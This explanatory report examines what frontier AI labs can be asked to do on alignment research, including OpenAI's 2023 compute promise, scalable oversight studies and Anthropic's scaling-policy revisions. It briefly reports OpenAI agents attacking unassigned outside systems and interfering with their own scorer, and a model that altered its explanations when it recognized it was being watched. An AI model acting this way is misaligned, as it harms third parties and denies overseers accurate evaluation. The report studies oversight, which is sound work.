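# What frontier AI labs can reasonably be expected to do on alignment research, and how to set and check those expectations

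## What alignment research is and why labs are asked to do it

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to find out whether they do. The companies that build and sell the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also do much of this research on keeping AI under human control. People in the field call these companies labs, or frontier developers, because they train models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do.

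The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence for governments, defines alignment as a system's tendency to act in keeping with what people intend, what they value or the norms they hold. Which people count varies, and they may be the system's developer, its user, a particular community or everyone in society. A model that helps its user build a weapon is aligned with that user's intentions but dangerous to others, so alignment can only be one part of safety.

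### The kinds of work

In a typical alignment experiment, researchers train a model to misbehave and then check whether their detection methods catch it. A method that misses a planted fault can't be trusted to find one that arose by accident. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of a new team, includes tests of this sort in its research plan.

*Superalignment*, in that title, means alignment research aimed at systems more capable than the people who must supervise them. It was also the name of the team, which OpenAI ran from 2023 to 2024. The researchers had no superhuman model to practise on, so they had a small, weak model supervise a larger, stronger one in place of a person. Colin Burns and Pavel Izmailov presented this work, called weak-to-strong generalization, at an OpenAI Forum event.

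*Safety research* includes alignment research as well as research on misuse, security, evaluation and monitoring. Researchers have shown, for instance, that developers can filter a model's training data so that it never learns dangerous information about biological threats. This protects the public regardless of the model's inclinations, because the model does not have the information to share.

*Safety operations* means running safeguards that already exist. Examples include closing the accounts of users caught committing crimes and repairing the lab's own software. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Labs should do this work, but it yields little new knowledge about how to align a model, and a lab can hire many people for it without adding any alignment researchers.

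*Capability research* is research that mainly makes models more able. It recently produced techniques that let a model use more processing on a question by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues credit these techniques with particularly large gains on hard problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

Every kind of research uses *compute*, the processing capacity that labs need to train, study and run models. The usual unit is the chip-hour, one chip running for one hour. To learn how a large model behaves, alignment researchers have to run it thousands of times, and often have to train altered copies of it. The lab could otherwise use those chip-hours to serve customers or train its next model.

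### The supervision problem

The case for treating superalignment as a separate subject rests on a weakness in how developers train today's models. A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This alone does not make it a useful or safe assistant, so the developer asks people to rate its answers, treats the ratings as a reward, and adjusts the model to make the kinds of answers people rated highly more likely. This second step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

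RLHF rewards a model for answers that raters approve of. This works well as long as raters can tell good answers from bad ones. But if a rater unknowingly approves several thousand lines of code that contain a subtle flaw, the model gets the same reward as it would for sound code. Over many such ratings, training favours answers that look right to raters, whether or not they are right. Developers already use AI systems for part of the rating, but somebody still has to decide whether those systems rate well.

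RLHF also shows why it is hard to sort research into safety and capability. It makes models follow instructions, which alignment researchers want, but it also makes them worth far more to customers. People call such work *dual-use research* because it advances both safety and capability, and a lab could count it as either.

Human supervision can fail because there is too much work to review, as well as because the work is too difficult to judge. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how autonomous systems go wrong, says that human supervision does not scale easily when a system works faster than a person can review or works outside the reviewer's expertise. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and so the current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence".

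It is still unclear how close that point is, though researchers have begun to measure it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items from tasks like those AI overseers face, such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan. Groups of three raters, deciding by the most common answer, were right 62.5% of the time, and an AI model working alone was right 65.3% of the time. This near-tie is weak evidence, because the researchers had picked tasks on which models score below 70% and recruited online workers rather than specialists as raters.

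The more troubling result concerns AI assistance, which many hope will help people check AI. In one arm of the study, raters saw three candidate answers from the model, each with a short rationale. Their overall accuracy barely changed, but it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items that the model got wrong by itself and rose on those it got right. A second form of assistance, using a different model, produced a similar drop. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared conditions without establishing cause. If the pattern holds, though, this kind of assistance weakens human checking when the model is wrong, which is when checking is useful.

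Researchers call the search for better methods *scalable oversight*. One candidate is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides between them, on the theory that judging an argument is easier than doing the task. Engels and colleagues (2025) tested several such methods on four games. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a frontier lab using these methods in production, though labs may use methods they have not described publicly.

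### Why people ask the labs

The simplest reason to ask labs to do alignment research is that they create the risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the danger depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He says that whether a company loses control of a model depends on how carefully it trains the model, how well it can examine the model's internal workings, and whether it is willing to hold the model back when something looks wrong. Outsiders can influence those choices, but the lab makes most of them.

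Labs also have the models and information that the research needs. Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any available to the public, and private knowledge of their training data and of the safety problems that came up during development. Building a comparable model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a university cannot simply make its own. Shi and colleagues used a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, for the part of their study that required reading a model's internal states, because outsiders do not have that access to most frontier models. If a fault appears only in the strongest models, only the labs that own them can study it at first.

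This argument has limits, because plenty of useful alignment research needs no frontier model, and most of the people behind the rating study work at universities and small research organisations. A lab could also serve the same purpose by giving outside researchers access instead of doing all the work itself.

Labs have long made the argument from access themselves. Amodei (2023), in testimony to the US Senate, said that being at the frontier put Anthropic "in a strong position to develop safety techniques", since the best remedies for the risks of powerful AI often involve powerful AI. Critics point out that this is also a justification for building powerful AI, and Amodei concedes that a company in the lead accelerates the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, replies that Anthropic's example draws rivals into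 the race for superintelligence as well as into better safety practice, and that the harm outweighs the benefit if the best available practice is still inadequate. The two men disagree mainly about whether careful work by a competent company can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Their dispute has limited bearing on what to ask of labs, because a lab that defends its position at the frontier by citing the safety research it can do there gives everyone else a good reason to ask for that research.

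Labs are also asked to do alignment research because they profit from the systems that create the risk, and people commonly expect a business to pay for making its product safe. But profit can also conflict with safety. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, and according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, it had repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

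### Why labs may do too little unasked

Labs have to be asked to do safety research because everyone benefits from it while one competitor bears the cost. Suppose a method costs one lab $100 million to develop and, once public, is worth $40 million to each of five labs. Together the five come out $100 million ahead, but the lab that paid loses $60 million while each of its four rivals gains $40 million. Each lab would like the method to exist, but does better if another lab pays for it. Keeping the method secret doesn't solve the problem, because the rivals' models would stay as dangerous as they were, and an accident with any of them could harm people everywhere.

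Bengio and colleagues treat underinvestment in AI safety as an ordinary market failure. Companies have too little reason to spend money on preventing harm because many of the potential harms of AI fall on third parties, and the harms are often hard to trace to a particular product. Competition makes this worse, since a firm that delays a release for further testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. In September 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that safety measures such as monitoring "have significant costs", in remarks quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, but he argued that the expense was worth bearing.

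Labs also have incentives to work on safety. Customers dislike models that ignore instructions, so labs have a commercial reason to fix the misbehaviour that customers can see. Amodei describes another incentive, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He bases this on his own experience, gives no figures, and grants that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". Even if he is right, these incentives work best for safety that customers or job candidates can observe. They do much less for research on supervising systems that do not exist yet. The shortfall is probably largest in that research, which OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to do.

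### Why the question became pressing in 2026

AI systems now do a growing part of AI research. By early 2026 they were writing half of the new code at Google, according to figures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). In June, Anthropic warned in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this automation could amplify AI's other risks. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems that nobody had told it to target and tried to interfere with the system scoring it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Amodei cited the incident in September when he urged labs to slow down so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic has since postponed training its next model until January 2027.

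Automation could also help safety research. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on vast amounts of compute. But Chan and colleagues suspect that safety may be harder to accelerate than capability, because it is harder to measure. On a test, a model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour can look just like one that has stopped misbehaving. Automated researchers also produce more work for people to check, and may leave fewer people who understand that work well enough to check it.

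So there are good reasons to ask labs to do alignment research, but asking doesn't ensure that they do it. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, but half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never got it. Anyone who wants a better result has to decide what to ask of a lab and how much, and word the request precisely enough to leave little room for dispute. They also have to decide what to measure, who checks the lab's figures, and, in advance, what happens if the lab falls short.

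## OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its compute

OpenAI's promise to fund superalignment is the best-known case of a lab attaching a number to alignment research. Its terms were so loose that nobody outside the company can say for certain whether OpenAI has broken them. Many people remember the promise as broken, and misremember its terms as a fifth of the company's compute for a single team.

### The terms

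On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. The 20% is a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by that date, so later purchases don't increase it. The four years run until July 2027.

OpenAI also aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within the same four years. A solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced other researchers in machine learning and safety. The company called this goal "incredibly ambitious" and warned that it might fail. That warning was fair, since nobody can guarantee a discovery. But OpenAI decided how to use its own chips, so it could guarantee the compute.

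The announcement is less clear about who was supposed to get that compute. Near the top, OpenAI introduced a new team under Ilya Sutskever, its cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, and dedicated the 20% to "this effort". Further down, it dedicated the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. It also said the team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT.

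Most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team moved into the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). So the compute was a large part of what was new, and Leike posted at the time that 20% "is not a small amount".

### What the team produced and how it ended

The team's best-known work is the weak-to-strong generalization paper of December 2023. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as able as GPT-2, many of them wrong. On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than the weaker model, but worse than it would have done if trained on correct answers. Poor supervision could therefore draw out some of a strong model's ability, but not all of it. The same month, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers working on superalignment.

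By then the team had effectively lost one of its leaders, Sutskever. In November 2023, he and other members of OpenAI's board voted to fire Sam Altman as chief executive. After the staff rebelled, Altman returned and Sutskever gave up his board seat. Sutskever never came back to work, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). OpenAI announced his departure in May 2024.

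Leike resigned the same week. He wrote in posts that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members of the Superalignment team that it was closing the team, after ten months, and moving them to other jobs in the company. John Schulman, another cofounder, would lead research on the risks of more powerful models, according to a Wired report cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team*.

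### How much compute the team got

The best on-the-record evidence comes from Leike, who ran the team. He wrote that it had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". But he gave no figure, and a team can be short of compute even when it receives a large share.

Everything more specific comes from half a dozen anonymous sources, who all told Kahn at Fortune that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team had a regular budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for new projects, but senior managers routinely refused. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati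 and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

Other parts of the account have less support. Only one source said that OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the 20%. According to this person, the team did not know whether to expect 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

The sources also disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal, while another said the team had faced it from the start. A shortage that began in November could be a result of Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman. If it began in July, OpenAI probably announced the 20% without a plan for delivering it, which would be a worse sign for other labs' promises.

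The six anonymous accounts call for some caution, because the sources may have had grievances and, having worked on or around the same small team, are not independent of one another. But they had a good reason to stay anonymous, since OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the equity of former employees who criticised it. (Altman said that he had not known about the clause and that OpenAI had never used it.) Their main claim, that the team never got near 20%, is very likely true, since it fits what Leike said under his own name and OpenAI's later answers did not contradict it.

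### OpenAI's reply

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike on X the next day. They conceded that it is hard to make a new technology safe for the first time, as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported. According to a forum copy of their post, *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, they offered to delay releases until models met the company's safety bar and promised to keep doing safety research "targeting different timescales". They emphasized rigorous testing and learning from experience with real systems. This didn't answer Leike's complaint about compute, though it is a defensible view of how to make AI safe and many researchers share it.

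In July 2024, five US senators asked in a letter whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment of "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was devoting to that research.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise to give 20% of its compute to safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He gave no figure for how much of that compute OpenAI had used so far. The next day, Altman restated the promise as "at least 20%" for "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post that appears in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

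OpenAI had a point, since it had never promised the whole 20% to one team and its 2023 announcement mentioned contributions from many teams. But "safety efforts" covers far more than superintelligence alignment. It can include misuse filters and the monitoring of ChatGPT, which a company with a popular product has to run anyway. In 2023, OpenAI had described the safety of current models as separate, existing work. Under Altman's wording, it could count the compute for that work toward the 20% and meet the target without giving superalignment any more compute.

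The senators also left the words "secured to date" out of their question, and Altman left them out of his answer. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, by the law professor Peter Salib (2024), omits them too, describing the promise as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources for the team. Without those three words, the promise sounds many times larger.

### What 20% could mean

Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the difference. Suppose that OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and that its total compute tripled every year. It would have 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units at the start of years one, two, three and four.

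OpenAI could have set aside 20 of the original 100 units and let alignment researchers use them throughout. It could also have treated the 20 units as a budget for the whole period, and either spread it evenly at 5 units a year or held most of it back until the end. The table compares these readings with the popular one, in which alignment gets a fifth of whatever OpenAI has at the time. The last column shows the total compute researchers could use in unit-years, where a unit-year is one unit running for one year.

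| Reading of the promise | Share of fleet, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total unit-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the current fleet | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |
| A constant 20 units | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| 5 units a year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 2 units a year, then 14 in year 4 | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 20 |

The largest total is forty times the smallest. In this example, OpenAI's fleet provides 4,000 unit-years over the whole period, so a constant 20 units would be 2% of the company's compute and 5 units a year would be 0.5%. Slower growth would narrow the gap but not close it. If the fleet only doubled each year, those two readings would be about 5% and 1.3%.

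Promising a fixed amount of compute is not deceptive in itself. Twenty units provide as much computation in the fourth year as in the first, and a company that expects to grow quickly may hesitate to commit a fifth of all the compute it will ever buy. But alignment researchers need to study the newest models, which tend to take more compute to run and retrain, so a fixed amount would probably support fewer useful experiments each year.

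The table also shows why the Fortune account cannot prove a breach. The team existed only in the first year. If OpenAI meant a constant 20 units for the team, it owed all 20 from the start and did not deliver them. If it meant 5 units a year, the team was due 5% of the original compute, and none of the sources told Kahn whether it got more or less than that. If OpenAI meant to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, little was due by May 2024, and it still has until July 2027. Work by other teams may also have counted toward the promise.

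Even so, OpenAI treated the team badly. It used the 20% promise to recruit researchers and to show the public that it was serious, then refused the team's requests for chips. If Kahn's source is right, it also never told the team when the promised compute would come, which it could have done if it planned to deliver later.

### Six faults in the promise

The same weaknesses could turn up in any lab's promise, including one that its leaders sincerely mean to keep.

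1. The total was unclear. "Secured" could mean chips that were already running, or also chips on order and cloud capacity under contract for later years. OpenAI did not publish the amount under either definition, so outsiders could not work out what 20% of it came to.
2. There was no schedule. OpenAI could fall behind for three years and still claim that it would catch up in the fourth. If it had named the chip-hours due each year, the team could have pointed to a missed date.
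3. OpenAI did not define which work qualified. "Superintelligence alignment" has no agreed boundary, so the company could count dual-use research towards the 20%. A year later the company was counting "safety efforts" of every kind.
4. Nobody outside could check. OpenAI alone kept the records of who used its chips, and the employees who knew what the team received risked their equity if they talked. The public heard of the shortfall only after the team had closed.
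5. Nothing followed from a shortfall. OpenAI did not offer to delay a model, return the compute later or even explain itself if it fell short. The senators could ask questions, but their letter did not oblige the company to answer them.
6. The team depended on two leaders. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. He was gone in practice after four months, and when Leike left as well, OpenAI closed the team within days.

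The last of these is easy to overlook because a famous scientist leading a team looks like a sign of commitment. Sutskever's standing helped the team at first, but it left the team's budget exposed to a boardroom fight that had little to do with alignment research.

### Whether closing a team means that the work stopped

Salib thinks the end of Superalignment showed that OpenAI was "no longer taking catastrophic AI risk seriously". He finds it implausible that OpenAI had solved the problem, or concluded that its models would never become dangerous, and that the team's leaders were only defending an obsolete department. Sutskever and Leike, he argues, could easily have moved to well-paid work on making models more capable. He allows that people inside OpenAI might reasonably have disagreed about the risk, but still thinks it was reckless to close such a team after ten months.

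His argument works well against the idea that the leaders were protecting their jobs, but it is weaker evidence about the research, because he infers the whole company's priorities from the departure of several people. OpenAI said that it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, takes that explanation seriously, though he grants that critics have good reason to doubt whether the new structure will give safety enough priority. The change could make sense, because alignment researchers who sit with the people training the next model can find problems earlier and get their fixes adopted, while a separate team may write papers that nobody uses. However, product deadlines may take over the researchers' time.

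Departures are stronger evidence than the new structure. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left within months. This is one critic's estimate, and he had quit because he lost trust in the company's leaders. But Schulman was among those who had left, within three months of OpenAI choosing him to take over the work. He and Leike both went to Anthropic, so the field did not lose their work.

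OpenAI has reorganized its safety teams several times since, and the teams' names can mislead. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had closed its Mission Alignment team, moved its seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote its mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. A TechCrunch article that Ftrain quotes describes the team's job as communicating that mission to the public and to employees, so the closure is almost no evidence of how much alignment research OpenAI does.

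The dispute over the preparedness team is more serious, because that team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* relayed the report and OpenAI's explanation that it was streamlining before selling shares to the public. Senior staff in separate teams reportedly took over subjects such as biological and cyber risk.

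OpenAI then denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain. In both accounts, different people are in charge of different risks. The accounts disagree on whether those people still form a team. An outsider can't settle that from job titles or an organization chart, and would need to know how many people still do the work, how much compute they can use, and whether any of them can delay a release.

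## What can fairly be asked of a lab under competition

A request can be unfair to a lab because no lab could guarantee the result, as with OpenAI's aim of solving superintelligence alignment within four years. It can also be unfair because a lab that met it would fall behind any rival that refused. Anyone deciding what to ask of a lab needs to tell these cases apart before drafting the request.

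### Five requests

People often ask labs to commit staff, money and compute to safety research. Over several months in 2026, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees into safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

A lab can also publish a research agenda, so outsiders can see which problems it plans to work on. Anthropic does this in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal in Anthropic (2026) is to introduce systematic measures to ensure that its model, Claude, follows its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Another is to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of misconduct by employees or models.

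Publishing safety findings is a separate request, because a lab can announce its plans and then withhold the results. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that misaligned outcomes on one internal test had fallen from 18.8% with an earlier model to 3.4%. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* relates that OpenAI also disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and that the model had begun to recognize when it was being watched and to alter its explanations. The disclosure about monitoring reflects poorly on Astra, but it is useful to every lab that reads its models' reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

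Labs can also support outside researchers with grants, as OpenAI did with its $10 million for superalignment work in 2023, or with access to their models. Access ranges from early use of a model to working inside the company. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to that of an employee. According to thezvi, the two companies have so far given less access than that, partly to protect trade secrets.

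The most demanding request is that a lab delay a more capable model while safety research catches up. For example, Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic recently decided to start training its next model at least six weeks late.

### Four tests of a reasonable request

A request is reasonable if the lab can carry it out by its own decision, if doing so would reduce the risk or help others reduce it, if outsiders can find out whether the lab did it, and if the lab can keep doing it when its rivals do not. The table applies these tests to the five requests.

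| Request | In the lab's power? | Bears on the risk? | Can outsiders check? | Survives competition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for safety research | Yes | Yes, if they pay for research and not only for routine safeguards | Only with the lab's internal records | A modest share does, a very large one may not |
| A published research agenda | Yes | Indirectly | Easily | Yes |
| Publication of safety findings | Yes | Yes, when others can use them | Partly, since nobody outside sees what the lab withholds | Mostly, except where a finding also helps rivals build better models |
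| Access and grants for outsiders | Yes | Yes, if the access suits the research | Yes, by asking the researchers | Grants do, deep access is harder |
| Restraint when research lags | Yes | Most directly | Release dates are public, training dates are not | Weeks do, years probably do not |

The tests conflict. A research agenda costs a lab little and is easy to check, but it reduces no risk unless someone has the staff and compute to carry it out. Restraint can reduce risk even if the research fails, because a model that isn't built can't do harm, but rivals can exploit it more easily than any other request.

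All five requests are within a lab's power, but some well-known demands are not. The research organisation RAND has graded the security a lab would need to stop thieves from copying its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The highest grade, SL5, is meant to stop priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. A lab could not keep a promise to reach SL5 by next year, but it could reasonably promise to fund research towards it.

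### The argument that no lab can act alone

When people ask for restraint or heavy spending, labs usually reply that their rivals would overtake them. The public would have little reason to care if the only loss were one company's market share. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) makes a stronger argument based on safety. It argues that if a careful lab stopped while others continued, dangerous systems would arrive almost as soon, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful lab would also lose the advanced models it needs for safety research and much of its influence over other companies and governments.

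How quickly a lab that pauses would lose its lead depends on how close its rivals are. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that only a few months usually separate the leading US labs, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six months to a year, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla put the gap between the best closed American models and their open-weight competitors, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, at just over four months. If a lab three months ahead of a rival advancing at the same speed stopped for six weeks, it would keep about half its lead. If it stopped for a year, it would end up nine months behind.

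In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs wrote in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing it. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they wanted the ability to slow down if that became necessary, not a pause.

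The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). About 10% of employees at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind signed, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories disagreed about the remedy. In comments quoted by The Decoder, John Schulman, by then chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, preferred that labs design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he considered a plan better than a panicked response to a crisis.

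The letter is good evidence that labs won't slow down alone, because several signatories help set the pace at their own companies and will probably do as they say. It is weaker evidence that labs couldn't slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had been forced to pause its own model training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so at least one lab stopped for a time without waiting for the others. The letter also concerns only the pace of automated research. Its signatories did not claim that competition prevents a lab from hiring more alignment researchers or publishing what they find.

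### How Anthropic replaced its pause pledge

Anthropic has done more than any other lab to put the argument from competition into policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, was the first safety framework, a published policy on which dangers a lab tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The original RSP set out the safeguards needed at each level of model capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, quotes Anthropic's later description of the policy as a "public commitment" to hold back any model that could do catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

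The pledge always had an escape clause. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version had a much broader clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act.

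In version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the language that implied a pause and divided its safeguards into two lists: what it plans to do whatever its rivals do, and what it thinks every frontier developer should do but says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. The lists differ most clearly on AI that can do AI research, where the threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one.

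At that point, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, assess Claude's behaviour systematically and publish the findings for an outside expert to review. Its recommendation for the industry is far more demanding. Each developer should make a strong argument that nobody could use its models to cause a catastrophe, not even its own chief executive or users backed by a major state, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic's plans for itself are mostly tasks, and a lab could complete them all without reaching the level of safety that Anthropic recommends for the industry.

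Anthropic also added two regular publications. Its Roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic promises to grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Its Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it decided to proceed. The company kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version as of July 2026, still has separate sections for the industry recommendations and for promises that depend on competitors.

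Competition was only part of the company's explanation. Anthropic also found the danger thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the US government had moved towards promoting competitiveness instead. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

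In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi criticizes Anthropic for abandoning many previous commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous, and treats the change as a question of trust. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was binding and failed to correct them. They also think the world lost a useful warning, because governments would have noticed if Anthropic had paused, but probably won't react the same way if it publishes a report calling the risk unacceptable and then releases the model anyway.

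The physicist Max Tegmark blames the companies for the race. He told Axios that it might not have escalated "if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law". Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* reproduces part of the interview. Williams and Freund made the related complaint that a company blaming a collective problem should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone. Amodei has since proposed such rules.

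Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to prefer it, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not honour. They had never expected Anthropic to pause. That is a reasonable defence of dropping the pledge to pause, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic replaced it with so little that is binding. They suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals. Rivals could not have gained much from such a promise, so competition is a poor reason for leaving it out.

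### Where the argument holds and where it doesn't

The argument from competition is strongest against a long halt by one lab. Within a year, that lab would probably be studying models behind the frontier, while its rivals would have slowed little if at all. Even here, the argument assumes that the lab is more careful than those that would overtake it. Every lab can believe this about itself, but they can't all be right. The argument also assumes that rivals are careless, and outsiders may be too quick to believe this of Chinese companies in particular. ByteDance has set up an Alignment & Preparedness team to study the risks of more capable systems, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. The team's existence doesn't show how much influence it has, but it is a reason not to take rivals' indifference for granted.

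Shorter delays are easier for a lab to accept. Nine months after dropping its pause pledge, Anthropic chose a delay of at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial". Mynavi News reports that the company is also testing a rule that keeps a new frontier model out of capability research for 14 days after training, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of everyone. These two periods give a rough indication of how much restraint the company thinks it can manage alone, and how much more it would accept if its rivals had to do the same.

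Competition is a weak excuse for refusing to publish safety findings. Reporting how a model deceived a monitor embarrasses the lab, but it doesn't reveal how to train a better model. thezvi observes that risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google often contain things that embarrass them, and these companies are still among the leading labs. But a training technique that makes a model more honest may also make it more useful, and an exact description of how to defeat a safeguard may help criminals. A lab can fairly delay or redact those details while still disclosing that the problem exists.

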